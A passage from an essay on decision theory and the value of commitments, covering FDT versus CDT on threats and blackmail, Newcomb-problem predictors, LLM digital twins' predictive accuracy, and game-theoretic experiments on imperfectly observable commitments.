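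Meacham rejects the principle anyway. An agent with a binding device has more options and so faces a different problem, and a rule's success there does not excuse its failure when binding is unavailable. Agents would also do better if they were omniscient, but nobody excuses a rule's poor results on the grounds that they are not. He accepts the weaker claim that a rule is not to blame for losses that no rule could avoid without binding. This does not excuse standard theory's losses, because some rules avoid them without binding.

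Meacham's own example is "committal decision theory". It scores every complete strategy, meaning a function from possible decision problems to acts, using the agent's initial probabilities and values. The agent then performs the act that the best strategy assigns to her present situation. She acts as she would have wanted to bind herself to act, so she would refuse the threat even if she had never made a vow or thought about threats before. Gauthier and McClennen instead start from a commitment that the agent has actually made.

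The rule has awkward results of its own. Meacham mentions an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar and knows he will probably drink if he goes in. His best strategy is to go in and stay sober, so under the rule he should go in, even though he will probably drink. A victim who adopts a policy of refusing but is likely to lose her nerve has much the same problem.

### How functional decision theory reaches its verdict

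An agent who follows the functional decision theory (FDT) of Yudkowsky and Soares needs no binding device. The victim asks what would happen if her decision procedure output "refuse" or "pay" in response to a threat. If it outputs "refuse", the threatener, which has a fairly good model of that procedure, probably leaves her alone, and her expected loss is 5. If it outputs "pay", the threatener probably threatens her, and she expects to lose 9.5, so she refuses. She does not treat the threat in front of her as fixed when she makes this comparison. When she considers refusing, she mostly imagines a world in which no threat arrived.

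The threatener's model doesn't have to be perfect for this to work. Yudkowsky and Soares say that errors in the model weaken the connection between prediction and act without removing it.

They give three arguments for acting this way, using Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. First, CDT and EDT agents would both want to bind themselves in advance to taking only one box. If it is rational to bind yourself to an act, they argue, it is rational to behave as though you had. Second, an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold so that she couldn't see the boxes, and it is odd for a rational agent to pay to avoid information. Third, FDT agents tend to end up richer.

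Gauthier relied on something close to the first of these arguments, and the coconut case is aimed at it. Yudkowsky and Soares think the third gives the other two their force. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) later set out the theory in a philosophy journal. It presents further counterexamples to CDT and EDT, including one where the best action is causally dominated, meaning that some other action has consequences at least as good in every case and better in some. Causal theorists remain unpersuaded. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) maintains that CDT gives the right answer in Newcomb's problem and in a series of simpler cases leading up to it.

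### Schwarz's one-dollar blackmail

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines that you have done something that would ruin you if it came out. A blackmailer who is extremely reliable, though not infallible, at predicting people's responses demands a single payment of $1. You are certain you will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. FDT recommends refusing because someone who refuses would probably not have been blackmailed. Schwarz considers this irrelevant: "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

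Schwarz also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people actually facing a blackmailer, CDT agents lose a dollar and FDT agents lose everything. FDT looks better only if the comparison includes the people the blackmailer left alone. He agrees that an engineer designing an agent should count them, but points out that the best design would then depend on the environment, and that nobody should build an FDT agent in a world where somebody punished such agents.

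Another way to build an agent who refuses is to make her proud enough to prefer ruin to submission. Refusing is then her best act even according to CDT. In the earlier numerical case, her pride would have to be worth more than 90 to her, the difference between the harm and the demand. One drawback, which Schwarz doesn't dwell on, is that a proud agent also refuses threateners who never tried to predict her, and her pride doesn't protect her from them.

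In another of his examples, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against children, the man might well not exist, and he values existing, even miserably. So FDT recommends that he have children, and he ends up much worse off than someone who follows CDT. This is an objection to how FDT determines what depends on a decision. A refuser's policy affects how people treat her, whereas the man is considering how his father would have acted if FDT had recommended something different.

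Schwarz also objects that FDT asks an agent to suppose something mathematically impossible. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept whatever follows from a false supposition, and everything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT gave a different answer, the opaque box would be both empty and full. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical, since people can reason sensibly about an unproved conjecture being false, even though that may be impossible too. Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who refuses, which is possible. This looks like an improvement for threats, since a threatener needs to know only what kind of person she is.

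A reader commenting on Schwarz's post quoted a defence of FDT, according to which the person facing the blackmailer might be only a hypothetical version of the victim in the blackmailer's reasoning. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and can do nothing to become hypothetical.

A better reply accepts that the victim is real and considers how reliable the blackmailer is. Another reader, James, pointed out in 2022 that FDT recommends paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. Suppose ruin would cost $100,000 and the blackmailer is equally good at recognising people who would pay and people who would refuse. By the same calculation as for any other threat, refusing a $1 demand is the better policy only if he misreads fewer than about one person in 100,000. Schwarz accepted that FDT might recommend paying in some versions, but insisted that his blackmailer could be reliable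 enough that FDT would recommend refusing.

Schwarz is right about that, but the concession makes the example much less damaging to FDT. Paying a dollar seems obviously worthwhile partly because a dollar is so little compared with ruin, and for the same reason FDT recommends paying any blackmailer of ordinary competence. The two sides disagree only about a blackmailer who almost never makes mistakes, and hardly anyone who would refuse to pay will hear from him. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement about that case from neutral premises.

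### When the victim knew she might be misread

The case for refusing after a misreading is strongest when the victim allowed for misreadings in choosing her policy. At 95% accuracy, she knew that five refusers in a hundred would receive a threat, and she included their losses in her calculation. When she finds that she is one of the five, she learns nothing that would have changed the result. Abram Demski, a decision theory researcher, defends this reasoning in his reply to MacAskill. He argues that a decision problem should include an account of how agents come to be in it, and that a policy should be judged by the probabilities in that account. The possibility of an error is part of the problem, so the agent must still count it after an error has happened.

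MacAskill's Bomb case shows how much this can demand. You must take one of two boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because she expected you to take the right one. Otherwise she would have put nothing in it. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. You have a note from her explaining her prediction, and you are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict you again. FDT recommends the left box. Taking it as a policy saves you $100 in all but one case in 10²⁴, so it is the better policy unless you value avoiding a slow death at more than $10²⁶.

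MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one. The misread victim also violates it if she is certain that the threatener will follow through. Demski answers that the story includes other ways things could have gone, and that the advice is best across all of them. This answer is coherent, but it requires the person facing the bomb to burn for the sake of outcomes she knows did not happen.

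An agent who judges policies by their prospects in advance can still act on what she learns, because a policy can give different instructions for different observations. MacAskill suggested that under FDT, someone who had expected to prefer avocado sandwiches would keep choosing them even after finding that she prefers hummus. Demski replied that the best policy from the start was to eat whichever she turned out to prefer.

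The victim can use the same idea. Suppose a fifth of threateners send automated messages to everybody and the rest predict their victims' responses with 99% accuracy. She expects to lose 20.8 if she refuses everyone and 9.92 if she pays everyone. If she can tell the two groups apart, she can pay only the automated ones and expect to lose 2.8. Paying an automated threat is then part of her policy. But she must tell the groups apart by something careful threateners cannot fake, or they will start sending messages that look automated.

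The case is harder when the threat suggests that she misjudged the threatener. Suppose she was 80% confident that it read people with 95% accuracy and 20% confident that it did so with only 80% accuracy. Her average estimate was 92%, just high enough to make refusing the better policy. Because she is a refuser, a threat was four times as likely if the threatener had the lower accuracy, so when one arrives she should consider the two accuracies equally likely. Her estimate then falls to 87.5%, low enough that yielding is the better policy.

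An agent who chooses her policy again using her new beliefs will now pay. A strict follower of the policy-based theories will refuse, because she bases her response to this threat on her original estimate of 92%, which already allowed for the possibility of a less accurate threatener. She can still use the lower estimate to decide how to respond to later threats. A resolute chooser may pay or refuse, depending on whether her plan anticipated the change in her estimate.

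The strict approach looks worst when the victim's initial beliefs were badly wrong. If she had been certain that the threatener never made mistakes, a policy based on that certainty would require her to refuse, even if the threatener turned out to be guessing. Meacham notes that what his own rule requires depends on which initial probabilities it uses. They could be the victim's actual starting probabilities or those an ideally reasonable person would have had before seeing any evidence. With the second choice, she no longer has to suffer for her own bad estimate, but she may find it very hard to work out the ideal one.

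The argument for refusing is therefore only as good as the estimate it relies on. A victim who had good reason to think her policy was worth its occasional failures can consistently refuse. If she never considered that the threatener might make mistakes, she cannot claim to have accepted that risk, and her policy gives her much less reason to bear the loss.

### Rewriting yourself after the prediction

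An artificial agent that follows CDT can avoid only some of these problems by rewriting its decision procedure before anyone threatens it, as Soares and Fallenstein (2014) show in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. Suppose the agent is about to be copied and will then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy, where mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each and mutual defection 1. Before the copying, CDT recommends a rewrite that makes the agent cooperate, because the rewrite will cause the copy to cooperate too. If the chance to rewrite comes only afterwards, CDT recommends leaving the code alone, because neither can now affect what the other does.

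The rewritten agent takes account of predictions that the rewrite can influence, but it still treats predictions based on anything before the rewrite as fixed. The device that forces an agent to take one box has the same limitation.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the weakness with a case they call Retro Blackmail. A researcher has the original source code of a wealthy AI system. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. After he gets the code but before he decides whether to release the virus, the system can rewrite itself so that it will never pay. The researcher knows this and allows for it in his prediction.

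A CDT agent declines a rewrite that would make it unable to pay, even though the researcher would leave it alone if he could work out from its original code that it would accept. The agent reasons that he is studying the old code, and nothing it does now can change what a copy running that code would do. If the copy would accept the rewrite, the researcher will stay away whatever the agent does. If the copy would decline, he will release the virus, and an agent that can still pay will lose $100 million instead of $150 million. The agent concludes that the rewrite never helps and might cost it $50 million. The researcher foresees that it will decline, so he releases the virus.

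An agent certain that its copy would decline would even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite. Offering the rewrite before the researcher obtains the code doesn't help either, as long as the code he obtains is the original. An FDT agent accepts the rewrite because it expects a copy running the same procedure to reach the same decision.

The advantage of accepting the rewrite depends on how much the researcher can learn from the system's original code. He can use the code to work out whether the system would later rewrite itself, so a disposition to accept protects the system even though the rewrite comes afterwards. If he had only a few old records of its behaviour, and these were the same whether or not it would later accept, the rewrite would not affect his prediction and the CDT agent would be right to decline it.

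## Does it matter how the other party makes its prediction?

Retro Blackmail suggests that an agent can have very different reasons to keep a commitment toward two equally accurate predictors, depending on what they base their predictions on.

The other party can predict what an agent will do from statistics about people who resemble her. It can also reason about her decision procedure without running it, for instance by reading a program and proving what it will output. Or it can run a full simulation. In *When to take one box, when to take two*, the statistician Radford Neal argues that an agent should take both boxes if the predictor uses statistics and one box if the predictor simulates her thoughts. He thinks causal decision theory gives the right answer in both cases.

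### A Newcomb problem that somebody could run

Neal thinks somebody with "ample funds and flexible ethical principles" could stage Newcomb's problem today, though philosophers often treat it as science fiction. The predictor would sort participants into categories by such things as birthplace, height, brain volume and whether they have taken a philosophy course, and find out how often people in each category take one box.

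A predictor can be accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box without knowing anything about how any particular participant thinks. Suppose that 80% of the population belong to a category in which 5% of people take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor expects everyone to do what most of their category does, he correctly predicts 73% of the one-boxers and 89% of the two-boxers. He can make the two figures equal by predicting one box for everyone in the small category and for a random 13.9% of the large one. He then correctly predicts 77% of the one-boxers and 77% of the two-boxers, far above the 50.05% at which EDT begins to recommend one box.

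The predictor has to deceive people to get the statistics, because their answers to a hypothetical question may not match what they would do for real money. He tells a sample of people that they are in a genuine Newcomb problem and bribes witnesses to vouch for his accuracy. He then watches what they do and calculates how accurate he could really have been. If that differs from what he claimed, he tries again with new people and a different claim until the two figures agree. From then on, he can truthfully tell participants how accurate he is. Neal expects this process to settle on a figure above 50.05%, though he accepts that only a trial could show it.

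The participants must not know enough to work out the prediction themselves. Neal discusses a story by other philosophers in which an oracle, Cassandra, asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. Nearly all such students take both boxes. A contestant who is one and knows this can tell before she chooses that the opaque box is empty, as if it were transparent, so taking it alone would no longer be good news.

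If a participant doesn't know her category, perhaps because it depends on a gene variant, her choice is evidence about which category she is in and so about the forecast. Even a participant who knows her category may have no idea how other people in it choose. In one of Neal's examples, the predictor is 70% accurate overall, and 80% of the population is in one category and 20% in the other. A participant who knows equally little about how people in each category choose should estimate the predictor's accuracy at about 72% if she is in the larger category and 63% if she is in the smaller. Either figure is high enough for EDT to recommend taking one box.

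### The case for taking both boxes

Neal argues for taking both boxes by first considering easier cases, starting with the smoking lesion. Almost everyone agrees that the agent should smoke. Many followers of EDT can agree, because if the lesion works by creating a desire to smoke, she will notice the desire, and smoking then gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion. Neal therefore changes the case so that everyone has the same desire and the lesion affects which decision rule people follow. Smoking is again evidence of having the lesion, and EDT seems to recommend abstaining. It also seems to recommend paying a small fee to find out whether one has the lesion and then smoking whatever the result, which Neal thinks is plainly irrational.

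His next case is an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. If most of the population would take one box, the predictor fills every opaque box, and otherwise he leaves them all empty. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%. Someone who thinks she is typical, and has no other information, should believe that if she takes one box there is an 80% chance that most people would. EDT therefore recommends taking one box. But every opaque box has the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the objection that two-boxers end up poorer doesn't apply. The shopkeepers who faced extortion were in a similar position, because the gang knew only how many of them would refuse.

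Prediction by category is like the impersonal case, except that the forecast varies from one category to another. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, reading and diet, and perhaps also in how they approach Newcomb's problem. The predictor is right 80% of the time and may be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. Neal thinks that a participant who knew exactly how her choice was connected with the forecast would see that she should take both boxes. Since this holds for every possible connection, she should also take both when she doesn't know which one is real.

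The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, rejects this last step. He says the participant's choice is a sign of what is in the box only until she learns the connection, so the situations before and after are different problems and may have different answers. Neal's argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who agrees with Ahmed that a sign can be a reason for acting.

The argument is more persuasive about what a commitment can achieve. In the example with two categories, belonging to the small one raises a participant's chance of a full box from 13.9% to 100%, which is worth $861,000 on average. Resolving to take one box does not change her category, and it costs her $1,000. If she could change category before the predictor examined her, even CDT would favour doing so. Similarly, if kidnappers choose their victims by nationality because some governments refuse to pay, a traveller's passport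 may protect her, but her family's private resolve not to pay does not.

### When the predictor runs a copy

Neal thinks a predictor would need another method to reach 99.99% accuracy. A person's choice may depend on whether she recalls a certain memory, or whether her pencil breaks mid-calculation, and statistics about other people cannot predict these things. The predictor would have to measure her brain in great detail and then simulate her thoughts, along with the room she is sitting in. Present technology is far from able to do this. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, but Neal thinks a fairly good one may be possible in principle.

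He assumes that an accurate simulation of a person's thoughts would itself be conscious. The participant then faces self-locating uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which of several indistinguishable observers one is, because she cannot tell whether she is the real participant or the simulation. Suppose that in either case she wants the real participant to do well. If she is real, taking one box loses $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. With equal chances of being either, her expected gain from taking one box is

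½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

Her choice causes this gain, so CDT recommends taking one box. It would do so even if her chance of being the simulation were one in 1,000.

Both assumptions matter. If a simulated participant did not care about the real one, her choice could not affect anything she valued. She could therefore ignore the possibility that she was simulated, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, since the two have nearly identical thoughts and neither knows which she is. If the simulation were not conscious, he would treat it like a statistical forecast. The right choice would then depend on a disputed theory of consciousness, which is odd because the predictor's machine would fill the boxes the same way whether or not that theory is true.

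### Several unreliable copies

A predictor with imperfect simulations might run three of them, with some random variation, and go by the majority. Neal shows that a participant who knows this does best by leaving a little to chance. Suppose that she and all three simulations each take one box with probability p. At least two of the three simulations then do so with probability

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

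The real participant expects $1,000,000 × q from the opaque box and $1,000 × (1 − p) from the transparent one. The total is highest when

6,000,000 × p(1 − p) = 1,000,

which gives p ≈ 0.99983. She should take both boxes about once in 6,000 times.

A single simulation that takes both boxes is outvoted by the other two, so rare lapses hardly ever leave the opaque box empty, while every lapse by the real participant earns her $1,000. Her expected winnings are $1,000,000.08, only eight cents more than if she always took one box. The benefit would be worth having if the two sums were closer. If the transparent box held $500,000, the best value of p would be about 0.908, and she would expect about $22,000 more than by always taking one box.

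She reaches the same p from her own point of view. She has a one-in-four chance of being real, in which case taking one box loses her $1,000. Otherwise she is a simulation, and her choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). At the best value of p, the expected gain and loss from taking one box are equal, so she has no reason to regret whichever choice the draw gives her.

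Neal takes this to refute the idea that the participant and her simulations are one person who must always choose alike. The result also means that a commitment need not be perfectly reliable to satisfy a predictor who goes by the majority of several noisy readings. But it depends on the rules. In Nozick's version, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if he expects the participant to choose at random.

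### Predicting a decision without copying the person

Defenders of the policy-based theories argue that a predictor needs to model only the part of a person that produces the decision. For a simple decision that part is small, so someone who could never guess what you would doodle on a notepad may still know that you would take one box in Newcomb's problem. If he reasons accurately about that part, his forecast will vary with its output.

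Suppose a seller's bidding program rejects every offer under $50. A buyer who reads the relevant line of code can be almost certain, without running it, that the program will reject $45. This creates no conscious copy, so Neal's causal argument for one-boxing has no counterpart here. But the buyer would have made a different prediction if the program had contained a different rule, and the policy-based theories require only that dependence.

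Neal is unsure whether a model of a person can be too accurate to count as statistics but not accurate enough to be conscious. His argument that near-perfect prediction requires a simulation applies best to people whose decisions depend on incidental details, such as a stray memory or a broken pencil. Someone who follows a simple rule is easier to predict. If a traveller always pays her debts, the driver needs to know only that to expect payment. Adopting a simple policy can therefore let the counterpart rely on a partial model when it would otherwise have needed a full simulation.

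Neal sets artificial participants aside, although they would be the easiest to predict. A predictor could copy a program exactly and run it on a faster computer in the same artificial surroundings. He leaves open whether the two runs would amount to two conscious beings or one.

| What the forecast rests on | CDT | EDT | Policy-based theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics about similar people | Both boxes | One box, unless she can already tell what the forecast is | Probably both boxes |
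| Accurate reasoning about her decision procedure | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| A conscious simulation that she cannot tell from herself | One box, if she cares about the real participant | One box | One box |

### Where the dependence stops

A forecast depends on an agent's decision procedure if and only if the forecast would have been different had the procedure given a different answer. A forecast based on the agent's age or schooling, as in Sjölander's example, does not depend on the procedure, even if it is usually right because people of different generations tend to reason differently.

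Neal argues that prediction by category creates a dilemma for FDT. If FDT recommends taking both boxes, its followers will be poorer on average than one-boxers and will lose one of their main arguments against CDT. If it recommends taking one box, it must be because the earlier participants, whose choices supplied the statistics, used the same decision procedure. To imagine the procedure giving a different answer, the agent would then have to imagine that all those participants had chosen differently too. Neal finds this "a rather extravagant hypothetical".

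How much her procedure affects the forecast depends on how many of the earlier participants shared it. Suppose 1% of the people in the small category shared it, and all of that 1% took one box. If the procedure had led them to take both, the share of one-boxers in the category would have fallen from 55% to 54%, and the forecast would hardly have changed. If nearly everyone had shared it, the procedure would in effect have decided the forecast. Followers of a rarely used decision theory are like that 1%, so FDT should probably recommend that they take both boxes. They would then have to explain the one-boxers' wealth by the categories the one-boxers belong to, much as causal theorists do.

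Past behaviour is a less clear case. A borrower's repayment record shows the policy she followed when she made the payments. If she still follows that policy, the bank's forecast and her future conduct both come from it. If she resolved last night to become reliable, the record can't show that, and the bank will treat her as if she hadn't.

Many forecasts mix these sources, and overall accuracy may not show how much of the forecast depends on the agent's policy. In the threat game with the original stakes and a threatener who always follows through, refusing was the better policy if the threatener's accuracy was above 90.9%. Suppose the threatener correctly works out the victim's policy in a share t of cases and otherwise tosses a coin to decide whether to threaten her. Its accuracy is then t + (1 − t)/2, so refusing is better only if t exceeds about 82%. In Newcomb's problem with the usual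 sums, t needs to exceed only 0.1% for one-boxing to be the better policy. Information about the victim's age or schooling may improve the threatener's accuracy across the population, but it doesn't raise t.

### How well people and models predict individuals

An experiment that the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published in 1992 came close to a real Newcomb problem. According to Neal, 40 people answered several dozen questions, mostly about prisoner's dilemmas, and then faced one box with 20 points and another that might hold 250. The experimenters told them that a program from MIT had studied their earlier answers and predicted their choice. They said that 92% of those who took only the second box had found the points, compared with 17% of those who took both. No such program existed, but 65% of the participants took only the second box.

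Shafir and Tversky found that a simple rule applied to participants' earlier answers would have identified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. With these stakes, the break-even accuracy is 54%. Neal warns that the figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the rule using the same 40 people on whom they tested it. The stakes were also only about a dollar. Even so, answers to earlier dilemmas are a more promising basis for prediction than height or birthplace, because someone may well reason similarly about both kinds of problem.

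A face-to-face conversation can also reveal a person's policy. In "The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation" (1993), Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had strangers talk in groups of three for half an hour. Each person then played a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two and predicted what each would do. The predictions were substantially more accurate than chance. This is encouraging for the hitchhiker, who benefits from committing if the driver predicts even slightly better than chance. But it doesn't show that strangers reach the roughly 79% accuracy that Gauthier's constrained maximizers needed when they made up half the population.

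A newer kind of partial model is the "digital twin", a large language model that answers questions as a particular person would, using information the person has supplied. One early study built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. The twins reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they answered again later. Another early study used more than 500 answers from each of over 2,000 people, and its twins reached 88% on the same kind of measure.

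These figures mean little without a comparison. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies with people from the second group, comparing their answers on 164 outcomes with those of their twins. The topics included politics, privacy and sharing news articles. The paper measures accuracy by dividing the average gap between a person's answer and the twin's by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.833.

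| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age, education and politics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the twins hundreds of personal answers did not make them statistically significantly more accurate than giving them 14 demographic facts. The personal answers did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins predicted who would give higher answers than whom, but it remained weak. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. The interview study reported a much higher correlation, but calculated it across the questions each person answered. A model can do well on that test by predicting the answers most people give. *Psychometric Comparability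 of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) keeps the two measures separate for this kind of data.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem with forecasts of personality. Many models made predictions close to the population average or to their own defaults, which can produce a low average error without any insight into the individual. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

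In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), the twins of crowd workers missed the workers' answers by an average of 1.22 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.97 on the roughly half of the questions where the model was more than 75% confident. The paper calls this a high degree of accuracy, but always choosing the middle of the scale would miss by only about 1.7 points if people's answers were spread evenly, and by less if they clustered near the middle.

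### What today's predictors give an agent reason to do

If the answers to a yes-or-no question and the forecasts both split evenly, the twins' correlation of 0.197 roughly means that they are right about 60% of the time. The demographic facts alone would give about 57%. Refusing threats in the game above requires 90.9% accuracy, or a correlation of 0.82. The twins are far below that level, although the 164 outcomes were not threats or promises, and twins may do better on some narrow questions.

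Most of that 60% is also irrelevant here, because what a model infers from age, education and politics does not depend on whether the person keeps her commitments. Her earlier answers are more relevant, since some of them concerned economic choices and might reveal a policy she has held for years. A traveller with such a policy might have some reason to keep it even if the driver's only guide were her digital twin, because the fare is so small compared with her life that even a slightly accurate prediction would make paying worthwhile. If she resolved to pay only after answering the questions, the twin contains no information about that resolve.

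A victim of threats has much less reason to rely on such a model, and its errors could even harm her. Peng and colleagues list "hyper-rationality" among the twins' typical distortions. If that extended to threats, a twin might predict that its owner would pay whenever the harm was worse than the payment. A threatener who trusted the twin would then threaten someone committed to refusing as readily as anyone else, and she would suffer the full consequences of refusing without the protection that was meant to justify it.

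## What is a commitment worth if checking it is costly or unreliable?

A commitment can influence other people only if they find out about it. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) credit the economist Thomas Schelling with the point that a commitment gives an advantage only if it is irreversible and is reliably communicated to the rival. If a general burns his bridges in thick fog, he loses his retreat, but the enemy can't see that the bridges are gone and will attack as if they were still standing.

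In the calculations so far, reliability was a single number, the reading accuracy r, and the counterpart acted on what it read, but real counterparts may not always do so. If a counterpart has already worked out what you are likely to do, it may dismiss a surprising observation as an error, and if checking is costly, it may not check at all. In some games this destroys all the value of a commitment, even when the chance of error or the cost of checking is tiny.

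### A move seen with a small error

Suppose a manufacturer chooses her output before her rival chooses his. She can produce a large or an ordinary amount, and he can then produce a small or an ordinary amount. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) uses the profits below, with hers listed first, to illustrate an argument by the economist Kyle Bagwell.

| | He produces a little | He produces an ordinary amount |
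|---|---|---|
| She produces a lot | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| She produces an ordinary amount | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If they choose at the same time, she earns more by producing an ordinary amount, whatever he does. He knows this, so he produces an ordinary amount too, and each earns 4. If he can watch her choose first, she should produce a lot, because his best reply is then to cut back, and she earns 5. Her commitment is worth the extra 1. She has to be committed because, once he has cut back, she could earn 6 by producing less.

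Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens if the second player observes the first player's move with a slight error. Suppose the rival gets a report of her output that is right 99% of the time. If he is certain that she has produced a lot, he will dismiss any report to the contrary and cut back anyway. But if she knows he will do that, she can produce an ordinary amount and earn 6, so his certainty was misplaced. If he is instead certain that she has produced an ordinary amount, he will again ignore the report and produce an ordinary amount himself. She can then do no better than produce an ordinary amount too, and each earns 4.

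The only equilibrium in pure strategies is therefore for both sides to produce their ordinary output. In an equilibrium, no player could gain by changing only her own strategy, and a pure strategy involves no random choice. Bagwell concluded that any error, however small, eliminates the first mover's advantage. By this reasoning, a report that is right 999,999 times in a million helps her no more than one that is right 99% of the time.

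The hitchhiker did well to be a payer if the driver could read faces even slightly better than chance. That result differs from this one because the counterparts start with different beliefs. The driver initially thought that half of all travellers would pay, so a face could change his mind. If he had been certain that nobody ever pays, he would have dismissed every honest face as good acting, and the traveller would have had no reason to be honest.

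### Why a little doubt helps

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on considering only pure strategies. Players may also use mixed strategies, which choose between actions at random with fixed probabilities. Once these are allowed, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation, as long as the error is small.

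The manufacturer produces a lot 99% of the time and an ordinary amount 1% of the time. Over 10,000 games, she produces a lot in 9,900, and 99 of those lead to a false report of ordinary output. She produces an ordinary amount in the other 100, and 99 of those lead to a true report of it. A report of ordinary output is therefore equally likely to be true or false, which with these payoffs makes her rival indifferent between his two options. If he produces an ordinary amount after 51% of such reports, she expects 4.99 from either output, so she is indifferent too. Neither can gain by changing strategy, and she keeps 99% of her advantage.

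Her expected profit in this equilibrium falls to 4.875 when the reports are 90% accurate and to 4.5 when they are 75% accurate. Turocy calculates that the equilibrium disappears when accuracy is just below 75%, and her expected profit returns to 4.

The commitment works here because the rival has some reason to doubt it. She doesn't have to randomise on purpose to create that doubt, because ordinary human unreliability is enough. Suppose that when she means to produce a lot, she fails 3% of the time, because of a strike or a loss of nerve, and that the reports are still wrong 1% of the time. A report of ordinary output is then about 75% likely to be true, so the rival should act on it. Because he does, she should aim to produce a lot. In this game, the rival should act on the evidence as long as she fails to produce what she intended more often than the evidence is wrong.

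But the equilibrium without any advantage still exists, as does a third in which she produces a lot only 1% of the time and expects a payoff of 4.01. Van Damme and Hurkens propose a theory in which rational players would choose the equilibrium she prefers. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) found in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that, except for some special payoffs, at least one of the outcomes possible under perfect observation survives a small error. But when Oechssler and Schlag (2001) modelled players who learn or evolve, almost all the processes they tried could settle on the equilibrium in which the first mover has no advantage. Theory alone therefore doesn't determine how much an imperfectly visible commitment is worth.

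### Stickers in envelopes

Huck and Müller tested the question on students at Humboldt University in 1998, using payoffs in German marks that gave players the same trade-offs as the manufacturer and her rival. The first mover wrote her choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope and drew one of 100 chips from an urn. Depending on the chip's number, the experimenters wrote either a true or a false report of her choice on the outside. The second mover had to respond before opening the envelope. Nobody met the same opponent twice, so players could not build a reputation.

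| Accuracy of the report | Rounds | First movers who committed in the first round | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99% | 5 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90% | 5 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90% | 10 | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's equilibrium predicts that the first movers in the last three rows would learn to stop committing, but they learned to commit instead. The second movers seldom reasoned as his argument requires. When a report said that the first mover had committed, they went against it only 16 times out of 212, about as rarely as players who could see the move itself. Huck and Müller think the first movers noticed this and took advantage of it. They attribute the slight decline under perfect observation mainly to boredom. The journal version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), also reports no support for Bagwell's result among experienced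 players.

If the second mover believes every report, the first mover's problem becomes as simple as the hitchhiker's. With the manufacturer's payoffs and reports that are correct with probability r, she expects 3 + 2r from a large output and 6 − 2r from an ordinary one, so committing is better whenever r is above 0.75.

But the players needed practice. In the first round with 10% error, only 10 of the 31 first movers across the two sessions committed, which is much closer to what Bagwell predicted. Someone who will face a kidnapper or a desert driver only once gets no practice rounds. She may still find out how the counterpart has responded to other people's commitments, which would be more useful to her than knowing how accurate its information is.

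### Paying to look

Suppose the rival can see the manufacturer's output perfectly but has to pay a small fee to look. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, in many standard games, including those where firms compete by choosing quantities or prices, even a small fee leaves both sides with the same profits as if the rival could not look at all.

The reason is clearest when she can choose any output. For a given chance that he will look, she normally has a single best output. He can work it out without looking, so he saves the fee. She can foresee this, so she has no reason to keep to an output that was worth choosing only because he would see it.

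With only two possible outputs, she can keep him unsure which one she has chosen. Suppose looking costs him 0.02. In one equilibrium, she produces a lot 98% of the time, and he looks half the time and otherwise cuts back without looking. Her expected payoff is 5, the full value of her commitment, because the small chance of an ordinary output makes looking just worthwhile for him. A costly check can therefore support a commitment if the committed party's behaviour remains slightly uncertain.

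*The Fragility of Commitment* also finds that commitments regain their value when players are not fully rational. This fits the experiment, where the second movers tended to believe what they read, which protected the first movers.

### Alice, Bobble and the $7,000 test

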